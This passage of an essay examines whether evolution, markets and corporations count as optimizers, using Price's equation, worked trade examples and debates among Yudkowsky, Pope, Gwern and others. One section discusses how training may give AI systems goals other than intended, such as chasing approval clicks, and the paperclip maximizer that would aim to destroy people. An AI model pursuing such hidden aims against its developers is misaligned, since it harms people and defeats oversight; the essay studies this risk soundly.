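The formulas above follow one gene. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky used George Price's equation to describe how selection changes any characteristic, such as height. He picked it as the most important equation in evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in the average characteristic equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

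That version holds if offspring take after their parents exactly. The full equation, as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it, has a second term for when they don't:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E[w Δz] ÷ w̄

Here z is the characteristic, w is an individual's number of offspring, and a bar means the population average. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and E means an average over all parents. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect transmission.

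Suppose four plants are 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm tall and leave 0, 2, 2 and 4 offspring. Their average height is 25 cm, and they leave 2 offspring on average. The average of height times offspring is (0 + 40 + 60 + 160) ÷ 4 = 65, so the covariance is 65 − 2 × 25 = 15. Dividing by the average of 2 offspring gives a rise of 7.5 cm. A direct count agrees: if offspring are as tall as their parents, two are 20 cm, two are 30 cm and four are 40 cm, for an average of 32.5 cm. If poorer soil makes every offspring 3 cm shorter than its parent, the second term is −3 cm and the average rises by only 4.5 cm. If height depends entirely on where a seed lands, the offspring average 25 cm whatever their parents' height, so the second term is −7.5 cm and the average doesn't change.

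Doubling every plant's offspring would leave the rise at 7.5 cm, because only *relative* fitness counts. Yudkowsky applied this to a "Frodo gene", named after Tolkien's self-sacrificing hobbit, that saves an entire species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common as a result, because animals without it benefit just as much.

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* describes the equation as accounting and not as a law of evolution. It breaks down the change in one generation, but doesn't say whether the next generation will change in the same direction. For selection to build something complicated, the changes must accumulate, and Yudkowsky listed what this requires:

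- There are entities that copy themselves.
- They differ substantially in their characteristics.
- They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics go on being correlated with reproduction.
- Copying is faithful enough to preserve characteristics over many generations.
- New individuals frequently replace a large part of the population, which requires frequent deaths if resources are limited.
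- All of this continues through many generations.

Yudkowsky was answering Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that these conditions were not enough. A star that burns for longer is more likely to be in the sky tonight, but other stars do not copy whatever made it last. He made a related argument about firms. He also considered tiny self-copying machines whose instructions are encrypted so that a single error scrambles them completely. These machines would have almost no heritable variation. An assembly error might still pass from machine to machine, but if it cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, its covariance with reproduction would be negligible.

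One commenter accepted the list as an account of how complex structures evolve, but pointed out that a disaster might not need complex structures. If a self-copying machine has a switch that stops it from multiplying, a single mutation that breaks the switch could start exponential growth. This seems right, and it is a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, because knowing when selection can produce something as complex as an eye doesn't tell us when selection is harmless.

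### Powerful but inefficient

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the book version of a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky judged evolution extremely inefficient and thought the remarkable thing was "that it works at all". It began by accident, and nothing had optimized it beforehand. A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, partly because she can make one part in anticipation of another that she hasn't designed yet. She can also post the code for others to copy. When snakes evolve a better venom, foxes gain nothing, and for this reason Yudkowsky liked to write "evolutions" in the plural. (Readers noted exceptions, since related species interbreed and viruses sometimes carry genes between species.)

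Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was underrating natural selection. Millions of organisms test different genes at the same time, so a whole population achieves more than the wait for one gene suggests. Another reader quoted the psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who had argued that random changes can lead to solutions no engineer would have thought of, because they aren't limited by an engineer's intelligence. Both points are fair, and they explain how such a slow process could produce a brain. But testing many genes at once doesn't remove the limit on how much a population can accumulate. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares put this limit at a handful of bits per generation for our ancestors. Everything they accumulated had to fit into a genome of 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750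 megabytes.

Yudkowsky wrote that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, so describing them as optimization processes is "understood to be an approximation". An observer can say that selection favours genes that copy themselves more effectively, but this doesn't give all of life a single ordering, because improvements in foxes are bad for rabbits. Selection also doesn't guarantee that a species will do well even by its own ordering, since a gene pool can evolve to extinction.

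Adam Ierymenko, a commenter on Overcoming Bias, raised a stronger objection in October 2008. He agreed that simple mutation and selection are slow and blind, but argued that most of evolution is no longer that simple because it has improved its own search methods. Biologists call this the evolution of evolvability. His examples included sexual reproduction, which combines useful genes from different parents, and transposons, stretches of DNA that move around the genome. Some organisms also mutate faster under stress, when their existing design is failing. He wrote that evolution "learns how to learn", and he thought it qualified as a very alien form of intelligence.

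Another commenter answered by quoting Yudkowsky's June post, which distinguishes what a process produces, such as cats, from the process itself. Yudkowsky had already accepted that sex, cells and DNA improved the process. He thought such improvements were so rare that biologists divide the history of life by them, and so simple that a good programmer would think of them within ten minutes. Nearly everything else that evolved did not change the search procedure, which became important in his argument about self-improving AI.

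The reply handles sex and DNA well, but the rest of Ierymenko's list less well. Adjusting the mutation rate under stress changes the search, even though it does not begin a new era of life, and counting only the famous cases makes evolution look more rigid than it is. Animals also choose their mates, so brains have long done some of the selecting. In the formulas, mate choice amounts to a larger s, which shortens the 768 generations, but a useful gene still has to spread through births.

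### An optimizer whose products have other goals

Arguments about AI risk use natural selection in a second way, which depends on how its products turned out. Selection favored genes that led to more surviving offspring, yet it eventually produced humans, who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The book's fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

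The supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels to explain the reasoning. A squirrel could in principle store nuts because it understood that winter was coming and wanted to live to breed. But that takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters before they had one. An instinct to hide nuts was much easier to evolve, and it worked. Such instincts can be shallow. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a leak they can see if an experimenter has made it silent.

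Human tastes have a similar origin. Sweetness was once a good guide to nutrition, so a liking for sweet things served roughly the same purpose as a concern for health would have. Once people became clever enough to manufacture sweets, the liking no longer served that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI because they think the way developers train it is more like natural selection than engineering. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a network, each in whichever direction improves the network's score. The score depends on behaviour, and more than one motive can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that earns approval may be acquiring a drive to help people or a drive to get them to press "thumbs up", and the training data may not distinguish the two.

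Two years earlier, the AI researcher Quintin Pope had already attacked the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He was mainly disputing a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while methods of controlling them fail. People who make this forecast often cite how fast humans overtook evolution. Pope traced that speed to an unusual two-level arrangement, in which evolution adjusts genes once a generation while each brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. In most animals the results of those brain adjustments are lost at death, but human culture began to save some of them. He calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not train billions of separate learners and then delete them, so there is no comparable waste for an AI system to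 exploit. He compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars teach other manufacturers almost nothing.

In a separate argument about goals, Pope said that we can't use the difference between modern people and their distant ancestors to predict how one trained AI will behave when its surroundings change. The evolutionary story treats humans as a single system that was trained on the savannah and then moved into a world full of sweet shops. Pope answered that a modern person's brain has been learning since birth in the modern world, from its own rewards and mistakes, so that person and a distant ancestor are the results of two different training runs.

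*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that differences can weaken evidence without eliminating it. If civilization had progressed steadily over millions of years, and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, everyone would count that as reassuring about AI, so our actual history must count at least a little the other way. This argument is correct and refutes the "no" in Pope's title, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence is. If Pope is right about the mechanisms, the evidence could be very weak. The response's other argument is stronger. If each person's values depend on the details of her upbringing, then an AI's values will presumably depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

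Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and they think the difference makes matters worse. Our ancestors benefited from seeming friendly. A small genome could not encode everything needed to fake friendliness, so genes that produced real friendliness were a simpler solution. Gradient descent sets every number in the network directly and can store a huge variety of conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find the simple, sincere solution. This is a serious answer to anyone who expects AI to become kind for the reasons that people did. But it also weakens the book's argument, because the less training resembles evolution, the less we can infer about its results from human history.

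*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong post, compares trained networks to dogs rather than to humans. Developers choose both the training material and the behaviour they reward, much as breeders did with wolves. Dogs now have lower baseline stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Gradient descent can also give a network an explicit concept of what its developers want, whereas no early human had a concept of genetic fitness to care about. The post acknowledges that understanding a goal is different from adopting it, and that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners they liked better.

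The best reply to Pope is that the central worry doesn't depend on evolution. In another supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Evolution is then one example of a process that selected for results and produced creatures with aims other than those results.

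Researchers can look for the same effect in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to the later training of language models, using a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. Every possible answer has a fixed score for some trait, so the transmission term is zero and the average trait changes at each step by exactly the covariance. Varying how the trait was distributed among the answers, while keeping the rewards the same, changed the course of the average trait but not that of the average reward. A trait can therefore spread because it happens to accompany rewarded answers, even though nobody rewards the trait. This is stronger evidence than the squirrel example, though a trait in a table of answers is still very different from a goal that a system would pursue against its developers' wishes.

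All of these arguments use an optimizer without a mind to explain where a dangerous agent might come from. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the single system that training produces rather than gradient descent itself, just as the danger to a rabbit comes from foxes rather than from the evolution that produced them. That system would have aims of its own and, unlike natural selection, could plan.

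## Markets as optimizers

If a market is an optimizer, it is a distributed one. Bakers and their customers can settle on a price at which every loaf sells, although none of them knew that price in advance or aimed for it. But a market is made up of people, who can plan, unlike genes, so it is harder to tell whether the market itself optimizes or only brings together people who would be optimizing anyway.

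The early Singularity Institute texts hardly discuss the question. They come closest in two posts that Yudkowsky wrote on consecutive days in October 2008, both replying to Hanson.

### "How smart is a human economy?"

An economist applying Hanson's production function to a factory can compare steel, labour and finished cars by price. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky objected that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Somebody has to decide what things are worth, and a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. That may not matter much for one factory, but someone who asks "How smart is a human economy?" can't rely on the economy's own prices, because they are part of what she is judging. A more powerful system might value the same resources differently.

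The same difficulty arises inside a single mind. Suppose a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing. Memory may really be twice as useful, or the mind may be twice as bad at using its processors, and the exchange rate alone doesn't show which. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had suggested that an AI should divide its computing power so that it would gain nothing by moving a little from one task to another. Expected utility would then work as a kind of currency inside the AI. Yudkowsky accepted this as a design principle, but an observer can't use it to judge how capable the whole AI is, since a badly run mind also has an internal exchange rate.

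In a comment during the same argument, he asked how anyone would measure success if "an AI or economy decides to eliminate money". The phrase likens an economy to an AI, as something that might have its own aims and reorganize itself to reach them. However, he was listing problems with Hanson's proposal and didn't pursue the idea.

His question has an answer in principle. An observer could rank outcomes by something other than money, such as how many children survive to adulthood, and ask how improbable the actual result would be without an economy. She would still face the usual problem with the baseline, but she wouldn't need prices.

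The next day's post, *Intelligence in Economics*, asked what a theory of intelligence could add to economics. An economist can take it for granted that steel and rubber go into a factory and cars come out. Yudkowsky wanted to explain where the car's design came from, and he traced it to humans, whose shared genes build brains with a common pattern. On this account, the intelligence is in the people, who use it in the economy. One reader asked what this predicted about economics that standard theory didn't, and added that a theory meant for building AI didn't need such an application.

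In Yudkowsky's comment section, another reader pointed out that Eric Baum, an AI researcher, had approached the subject from the opposite direction by trying to build a mind out of a market. Emergent Epistemology Salon (2008), the blog of a discussion group, reprinted part of the abstract of Baum's 1998 manifesto. Baum wanted many modules to solve parts of a problem and collaborate on the whole, and argued that self-interested modules would do so only under the right rules. These rules resemble those of capitalism in that they protect property and prevent modules from printing money.

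When LessWrong reopened the post for discussion years later, a reader in the thread *Seq Rerun Intelligence in Economics* used bits to measure investors' performance. An investor is credited with one bit of information that the market lacked each time her money doubles relative to what the average market return would have given her. The best investors beat the market by perhaps 25 percent a year, which is about a third of a bit. Over a 50-year career like Warren Buffett's, that comes to 16 bits. The arithmetic is correct, but because the market is the baseline, the calculation doesn't measure how much the market itself achieves.

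The most direct statement in these discussions came from a commenter on the first post, who wrote that if humanity had to submit itself to a "simple optimization process", capitalism would be the best bet.

### What a trade optimizes

Anyone who calls a market an optimization process has to say which outcomes it ranks higher. Economists have a partial answer, which a trade between two people can illustrate.

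Ana has twelve loaves and Ben has twelve cheeses. Each rates a basket by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of cheeses, so a basket with only one of the two foods rates 0. At a price of two loaves per cheese, Ben would like to sell six cheeses but Ana wants only three, so the price of cheese falls. At one loaf per cheese, Ben wants to sell six cheeses and Ana wants to buy six. They trade, and both ratings rise from 0 to 36.

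This result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division of the goods would make one person better off without making the other worse off. The price they reached is a simple case of what the economist Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a Walrasian equilibrium, a set of prices at which everyone's plans to buy and sell match. Under certain conditions, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, a result known as the first welfare theorem. Szentes stresses that it holds for "even wildly mis-aligned and self-interested agents", so Ana needn't care about Ben for their trade to be efficient.

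To prove this, suppose another division of the same goods would make Ana better off and Ben no worse off. Ana's new basket must cost more than she could afford at the market price, or she would have bought it. Ben's must cost at least as much as the one he chose, or he could have bought it and used the leftover money to do better still. Together, the new baskets would cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same 24 items at the same prices. The proof assumes that neither trader can manipulate the price, that both know what they are buying, and that the trade affects nobody else.

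*Price Recursion Is the Rational Theory of Reward*, a LessWrong post, describes the market's search in a way that would apply to a larger economy. Goods move toward the buyers who would gain most from one more unit, until every buyer of a good values another unit equally. Each seller needs to know only what buyers will pay. Because this procedure finds rare outcomes, it is reasonable to call it optimization even though it takes place across many people's minds.

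The trouble is that Pareto efficiency doesn't give a single ranking. Suppose Ana starts with twelve loaves and six of the cheeses, and Ben has only the other six. The price is still one for one, but Ana ends up with nine of each and Ben with three of each. That is efficient too, and so is a division in which Ana has everything, since Ben can't gain unless she loses. There are 169 ways to divide the goods in whole units. If each is equally likely without optimization, the power of the result depends heavily on the ordering:

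| Final division | If "at least as good" means for both people | If it means for whoever is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Six of each good to both | 7.4 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Nine of each to Ana, three to Ben | 7.4 bits | 1.1 bits |
| Everything to Ana | 7.4 bits | 0 bits |

An observer can still work backwards to a ranking that fits what the market did. If each person's welfare is the logarithm of loaves times cheeses, the nine-and-three division gives the highest total when Ana's welfare counts three times as much as Ben's. Ana also brought three times as many items to the trade, 18 to Ben's 6. In this example, then, the market reaches the division that a planner would choose by weighting each person's welfare by their wealth. If someone gave Ben three more of Ana's cheeses before trading began, the same market would maximize a different weighted total.

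People outside the trade have no weight in its outcome. If Ben smokes his cheeses and fills a neighbour's house with fumes, her discomfort doesn't affect the price, and the outcome looks efficient only if she isn't counted. If a government limited the smoke and sold permits for it, Ben would have to pay for the fumes, and trade would lead to a different result.

### Evolution, intelligence or neither

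LessWrong readers debated this in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* [sic]. The post accepted that evolution and human intelligence were optimization processes and asked whether markets were another kind. The writer was at first inclined to say no, because companies compete to survive, which looks like evolution, and because a market might just be a way of organizing human intelligence. But one optimization process can run on top of another and still be distinct. The post suggested that a true optimizer should be able to work without the other kinds, as evolution did before there were minds, and the writer thought an idealized market of simple selfish agents might meet that standard.

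In the best reply, a commenter rejected both the comparison with evolution and the proposed test. He argued that evolutionary theory is about things that copy themselves, while economics is about agents that trade, and that a market needs parts that behave roughly like agents, with preferences and budgets. Even so, he thought a market was a kind of optimization process, since it produces "highly nonrandom outcomes" that aren't a simple property of any one trader. He cited the welfare theorem in support but admitted that its assumptions were "ludicrously unrealistic" for human markets.

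Other readers had looser standards. One said a mechanism qualified if it solved a problem and learned from the past. Another thought it strange to ask whether a process designed to optimize something could be called an optimization process. A third noticed that people were using different criteria and proposed that everyone stop using the term. Only one asked "What do markets maximise", a question that the two-person trade makes hard to answer.

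A long side argument produced a more useful test. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, held that water flowing downhill was an optimization process. An opponent answered that a quantity can rise steadily without anything optimizing it, as a country's output might. Another commenter suggested that water lacks "retargetability", the ability to pursue a new target by the same mechanism. Natural selection sends a population in a new direction when the environment changes, and a person whose tastes change uses the same reasoning to make different choices, but it is hard to redefine "downhill" for water. Tyler objected that mathematicians who study optimization don't require this property, which seems to be true. It is still a good way to separate the interesting cases from the trivial ones, and markets pass the test easily because a tax, a permit or a change in who has money will redirect them.

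The strongest argument against crediting markets as optimizers is that they don't invent anything. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, calls a free market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers and arrives at a price, but somebody has to devise the offers. A company can hire its cleaners through the market, but the contractor must still decide who will clean what and when. Gwern places markets on a slow outer level, where profit and bankruptcy check the faster but fallible planning inside firms.

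This is much like Yudkowsky's complaint about hedge funds, and it is right about where new designs come from. But it doesn't show that weighing isn't optimization, since natural selection optimizes without thinking. Gwern also notes that under the ideal conditions in which a market finds the best allocation, a planner's computer program could find it too. Soviet economists developed such methods, and large companies now use similar ones on problems with millions of variables. If optimization is defined by what a process does, and the program counts as an optimizer, then a market that reaches the same allocation should count as one too.

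### Inadequate Equilibria

Yudkowsky returned to markets in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book he published online in 2017. It is about when a person should expect to do better than the society around her, and it covers markets in far more detail than anything he wrote in 2008.

Yudkowsky began with efficient prices. A stock's price is efficient relative to a particular person if she can't predict its average change. For example, she may think it has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and will otherwise stay the same. These possibilities average to zero, so she can't expect to profit. A superintelligence might predict the price better, and Yudkowsky suggested that the property should perhaps be called "relative efficiency". This partly answers his question from 2008, since it can be used to judge whether a given observer is smarter than one of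 an economy's prices, though not how smart the economy is.

He was careful not to describe markets as wise. In remarks that Econlib (2017) quoted, he compared them to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins from genetic instructions. He wrote that an economist who warns against interfering with wages has a mechanism like this in mind, but listeners hear that markets are wise and that a wage of $8 an hour is a judgment about the worker.

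Some prices are wrong even though nobody can profit from the error. In Yudkowsky's imaginary town of Boomville, 20,000 fools who think house prices can only rise are bidding for 10,000 houses, while another 10,000 investors correctly expect prices to fall. If the houses were shares, these investors could borrow some, sell them and buy them back later for less, and their selling would lower the price now. They can't do this with houses, so the fools keep bidding until half of them give up. Yudkowsky called such a market "inexploitable". It will contain many overpriced houses but few underpriced ones, because any investor can buy a bargain.

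Yudkowsky then extended the idea to things without a price. In his example, researchers will take on any project that promises two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for anything that brings them enough prestige, which he measured in "microHawkings", after the physicist Stephen Hawking. A project that would save many years of healthy life per dollar, but offers few citations and little prestige, won't happen. If the researchers were the only ones with the wrong priorities, one who cared about patients could find a willing funder. But when both groups have the wrong priorities, a single altruist in either group has no partner. He called a system like this "inadequate".

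Market prices can be accurate even when the institutions around them fail. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan had been creating too little money, at enormous cost. Japanese asset prices jumped as soon as people learned that the bank would create more, so traders apparently understood the problem better than the bank did. But traders don't set monetary policy, and an outsider who agreed with them couldn't get rich from an insight they already had.

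In his account, research optimizes for the wrong thing. People in research compete fiercely, and he argued that this competition keeps the problem in place because it leaves nobody with time or money to spend on patients. The projects they choose would score well on citations and prestige, but might be little better than a random selection when ranked by years of healthy life. In Boomville, by contrast, optimization is missing, because investors know that house prices are too high but have no trade that would correct them. A way to bet against house prices might fix that, whereas more competition for citations would not help patients. Neither system forms a plan to defend itself against reformers, as a dangerous AI might.

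Yudkowsky acknowledged that this kind of explanation is easy to abuse, since someone who relaxes her self-criticism can use it to argue that almost anything is inadequate. His main example is modest: his wife's winter depression, which had not responded to the standard treatment of half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. He found no study of much brighter light, hung more than a hundred bulbs around their home, and reported that this mostly cured her. One patient is weak evidence for a treatment, and he wouldn't bet at long odds that no researcher had ever tried much brighter light.

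Inferring a system's aims from its failures is riskier still. Yudkowsky credited Hanson with arguments of this kind, for example that an organization without a prediction market, where people bet on future events, must not really care about accurate forecasts. That may be true, but its managers may instead never have heard of prediction markets, or may be unable to agree on setting one up, in which case there is no hidden aim to find. To show that an institution is steering toward prestige, one would have to show that this assumption predicts many of its other decisions better than the assumption that it is disorganized.

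## Corporations as optimizers

Companies, unlike markets, have managers who set targets and plan how to reach them. Gwern quotes a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks at Earth through a telescope that shows organizations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture is green, because almost everyone is an employee. If groups of people can be optimizers at all, companies are obvious candidates.

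The early Singularity Institute's main text about firms asked a narrower question, which was whether they evolve.

### Selection without copying

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky accepted that firms compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms. But they don't copy themselves faithfully, which is one of the conditions he attached to Price's equation. Much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be duplicated for a spin-off. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build on only about four generations of results, whereas a useful gene needs hundreds of generations to spread. Even if firms copied themselves perfectly, Yudkowsky wrote, they would be at most ten generations into the equivalent of the earliest stage of life.

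Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are more competent than average. Yudkowsky estimated that people design complex features of firms that take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and that the question "Did it go bankrupt or not?" then adds "a handful of additional bits". The arithmetic supports this estimate. If half of all new firms fail, survival provides one bit of selection, and even picking the single best firm out of a million provides only 20. Natural selection exceeds this limit by selecting again among the winners' offspring, but successful firms don't produce good copies of themselves to select from.

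Gwern agrees, and adds that bankruptcy gives owners little information to learn from. An owner who knew only whether the business had survived would have one bit of feedback on millions of decisions, and couldn't tell whether the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city was at fault. Gwern also points out that large differences in efficiency between companies persist for a long time, whereas if firms evolved, the descendants of one superb company would have taken over whole industries by now.

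A commenter on the 2007 post objected that other firms will probably copy a firm's successful idea, without anything like biological reproduction. Another reader, John, replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had tried to introduce statistical quality control into American factories from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but few companies had adopted it, even after the government created a national quality award in 1987. Imitation can still accumulate improvements that selection would lose, but a manager has to recognize which of a rival's habits are worth copying, so this too relies on human judgment.

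All of this explains where a firm's design comes from, but it doesn't show that a firm is a weak optimizer, and Yudkowsky did not say that it was. Deep Blue never reproduced either, but engineers designed it and it played superb chess. His account could even suggest that a firm is a strong optimizer, because the people who work for it can put a thousand bits of design into a factory or a payroll system, which makes them far more powerful than selection among firms. It is unclear whether any of their results should count as the firm's own optimization.

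How much optimization power a corporation exerts depends on the baseline. A company that produces a new airliner has exerted an enormous amount compared with a world in which nobody does any work. If the baseline is instead the same employees working separately, only what the organization adds counts. That is still a great deal for an airliner, but it might be nothing for a poem.

### Machines made of people

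Two LessWrong writers argued that corporations were what the Singularity Institute feared. *The UFAI among us*, which Phil Goetz published in 2011, takes its title from "unfriendly AI", an AI whose goals would lead it to harm people. Goetz imagined an AI that used people as components, each doing part of a task, and asked whether readers would be less afraid of it. He wrote that they probably already belonged to one, since "we call them corporations." He thought corporations were good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at combining the weak evidence that many employees hold. He compared them to the AI of the 1970s.

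In the comments, readers discussed whether a corporation has goals of its own. In one example, Joe works for Apple and wants more money for himself. If Apple simply adopted its employees' goals, it would try to make Joe rich, but it tries to make itself rich instead. One reader replied that this indirectly makes money for Apple's shareholders, who are people too. Another mentioned that some critics see the pay of American executives as a sign that Joe and his colleagues have succeeded in getting the company to make them rich.

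The message-length test from *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to judge whether a corporation has a preference ordering of its own. If a company closes a factory that everyone who works there wants to keep open, the assumption that it seeks profit predicts the decision better than a list of the employees' wishes. If it overpays its chief executive for years while profits fall, the list may predict its behavior better. By this test, corporations have their own orderings to varying degrees.

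Corporations seem to value loyalty, status, alliances and independence, much as people do, despite having different needs. From this, Goetz drew the bolder conclusion that competition predictably produces such values, and that AIs would start out with something similar. This is harder to defend because corporations consist of people, as one reader objected, so they can't provide independent evidence about minds that don't. Other readers doubted the resemblance, pointing out that corporations merge, rarely get bored, and rarely give one another money without expecting something in return.

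Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he found it amusing when people "of a certain political bent" called corporations superintelligences. He thought they were diverting effort from a neglected global risk to "yet more tugging on the same old rope", and he noticed that they never said the same about governments or religions. His complaint was about priorities and consistency. He may have been right about the politics, but someone who calls corporations superintelligences can answer the charge of inconsistency by including governments and religions. The reply surprised one reader, who called the corporation "a great example of a non-biological, non-software optimization process".

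Another commenter raised a more substantial objection, that corporations can't "foom", the forum's word for a sudden, runaway rise in ability, so competitors, governments and customers keep their power limited. Somebody answered that corporations do change how they work, and even how they change. He suggested that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s with only that decade's technology would quickly outmanoeuvre its rivals. Gwern believes almost the opposite, that apart from gains due to new technology, the average corporation is hardly more efficient than it was 50 years ago. Neither offers a measurement. Even on the optimistic view, the improvement takes decades, which leaves competitors plenty of time to catch up.

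### Not versatile enough?

Sebastian Benthall made a more careful case in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (2012). By "organization" he meant a group of coordinated people together with their computers. He noted that economists routinely model organizations as having preferences, and that organizations have a lot of optimization power. If they raise enough money, they can also improve themselves by buying computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. The institute worried about a machine because of these same features. Benthall concluded that if the institute's argument was sound, people should also be concerned about organizations whose motives are very unlike human ones.

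He had already discussed the idea with Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, and quoted his answer in the post. Muehlhauser counted something as superhuman only if it was at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. Some organizations are better than most people at drilling for oil, but they usually aren't the best at writing novels or proving theorems. Muehlhauser added that organizations are limited by their members, who are not especially rational and whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

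Benthall replied that many organizations own warehouses full of computers. He also thought that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, so an oil company does not need to be able to compose music. That standard is too lenient, because it would make a pocket calculator, which is only for arithmetic, perfectly versatile.

By Muehlhauser's standard, organizations are not superintelligent, which counters Benthall's claim that many were "of supra-human intelligence". But Muehlhauser's reply does not affect Benthall's claim about their power, because versatility is part of Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence and not of optimization power. A chess program that can do nothing else, for example, still steers very powerfully toward won games. Muehlhauser himself had preferred to talk about optimization power in his chapter with Helm.

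The first commenter under the post wrote that organizations are very unlike potential AIs and suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. The next replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be right, because an organization's total optimization can keep rising even if each new employee adds less than the one before.

### Collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument clearer terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "speed" superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A "quality" superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. A "collective" superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. It does best on problems that divide into parts,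 and adding members or organizing them better improves it.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for hypothetical groups much more capable than current ones. No corporation could qualify at present, however powerful, because the definition compares a system with the best that already exist. The category is useful for thinking about the future, but it doesn't measure how powerful today's companies are.

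Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, noted that organizations are slow compared with their members. In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes on the chapter, she imagined someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than a person guarding her own gum. The company used its intelligence, perhaps over months or years, to develop the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Grace's notes also include Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. Benthall had made a similar point about organizations that pay for AI research.

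### Yudkowsky's list of differences

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on a website that he had helped to set up for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. He compared corporations with advanced AI one property at a time:

| Property | Yudkowsky's judgment of corporations | His reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides into many parts | Far better than one person | Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could |
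| Work that doesn't divide | At best about as good as a very able person | In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its best Go player, but would not have played much better than that player |
| General intelligence | Present | Employees can plan in any field, understand other people and deceive them |
| Accurate forecasts | Mostly absent | A share price often falls after the company does something stupid |
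| Good strategy | Unreliable | One person can often see a better plan than the one the company is following |
| Self-improvement | Slight | A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and few even use internal prediction markets |
| Speed | No advantage | A company thinks no faster than its employees |
| Coherence | Partial | An executive may give up profit for fear of prosecution |
| Freedom from rivals | Absent | Other companies, governments and the public are just as clever and just as fast |

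He contrasted this with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might rewrite its own algorithms, think much faster than people and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. For a problem too big for one human brain, it could build a bigger mind instead of hiring people who have to explain things to one another. If the next-best AI project were two months behind, this speed might make that lead decisive. The AI would also aim to turn everyone into paperclips, whereas even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at that.

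Yudkowsky warned against concluding that superintelligence can be no more dangerous than corporations, which we have survived so far. He also warned against calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, comes close to doing this. He considered the risk of a robot takeover very small and wrote that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. But he was asking how to make corporations behave responsibly, which is worth asking whatever the risk from AI.

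The first two rows of the table concern optimization power directly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an engineer can examine 1,000 designs before a deadline, and a machine has ten independent parts. Working alone, she can try 100 designs for each part, which is worth 6.6 bits per part and 66 in total. Ten engineers with one part each can try 1,000 designs per part, for a total of almost 100 bits. If the machine doesn't divide into parts, ten engineers can examine 10,000 complete designs instead of 1,000, which gains only 3.3 bits. (This assumes that they search blindly and spend no time coordinating.) A corporation can therefore be a very powerful optimizer when it designs airliners but only an ordinary one when it chooses Go moves.

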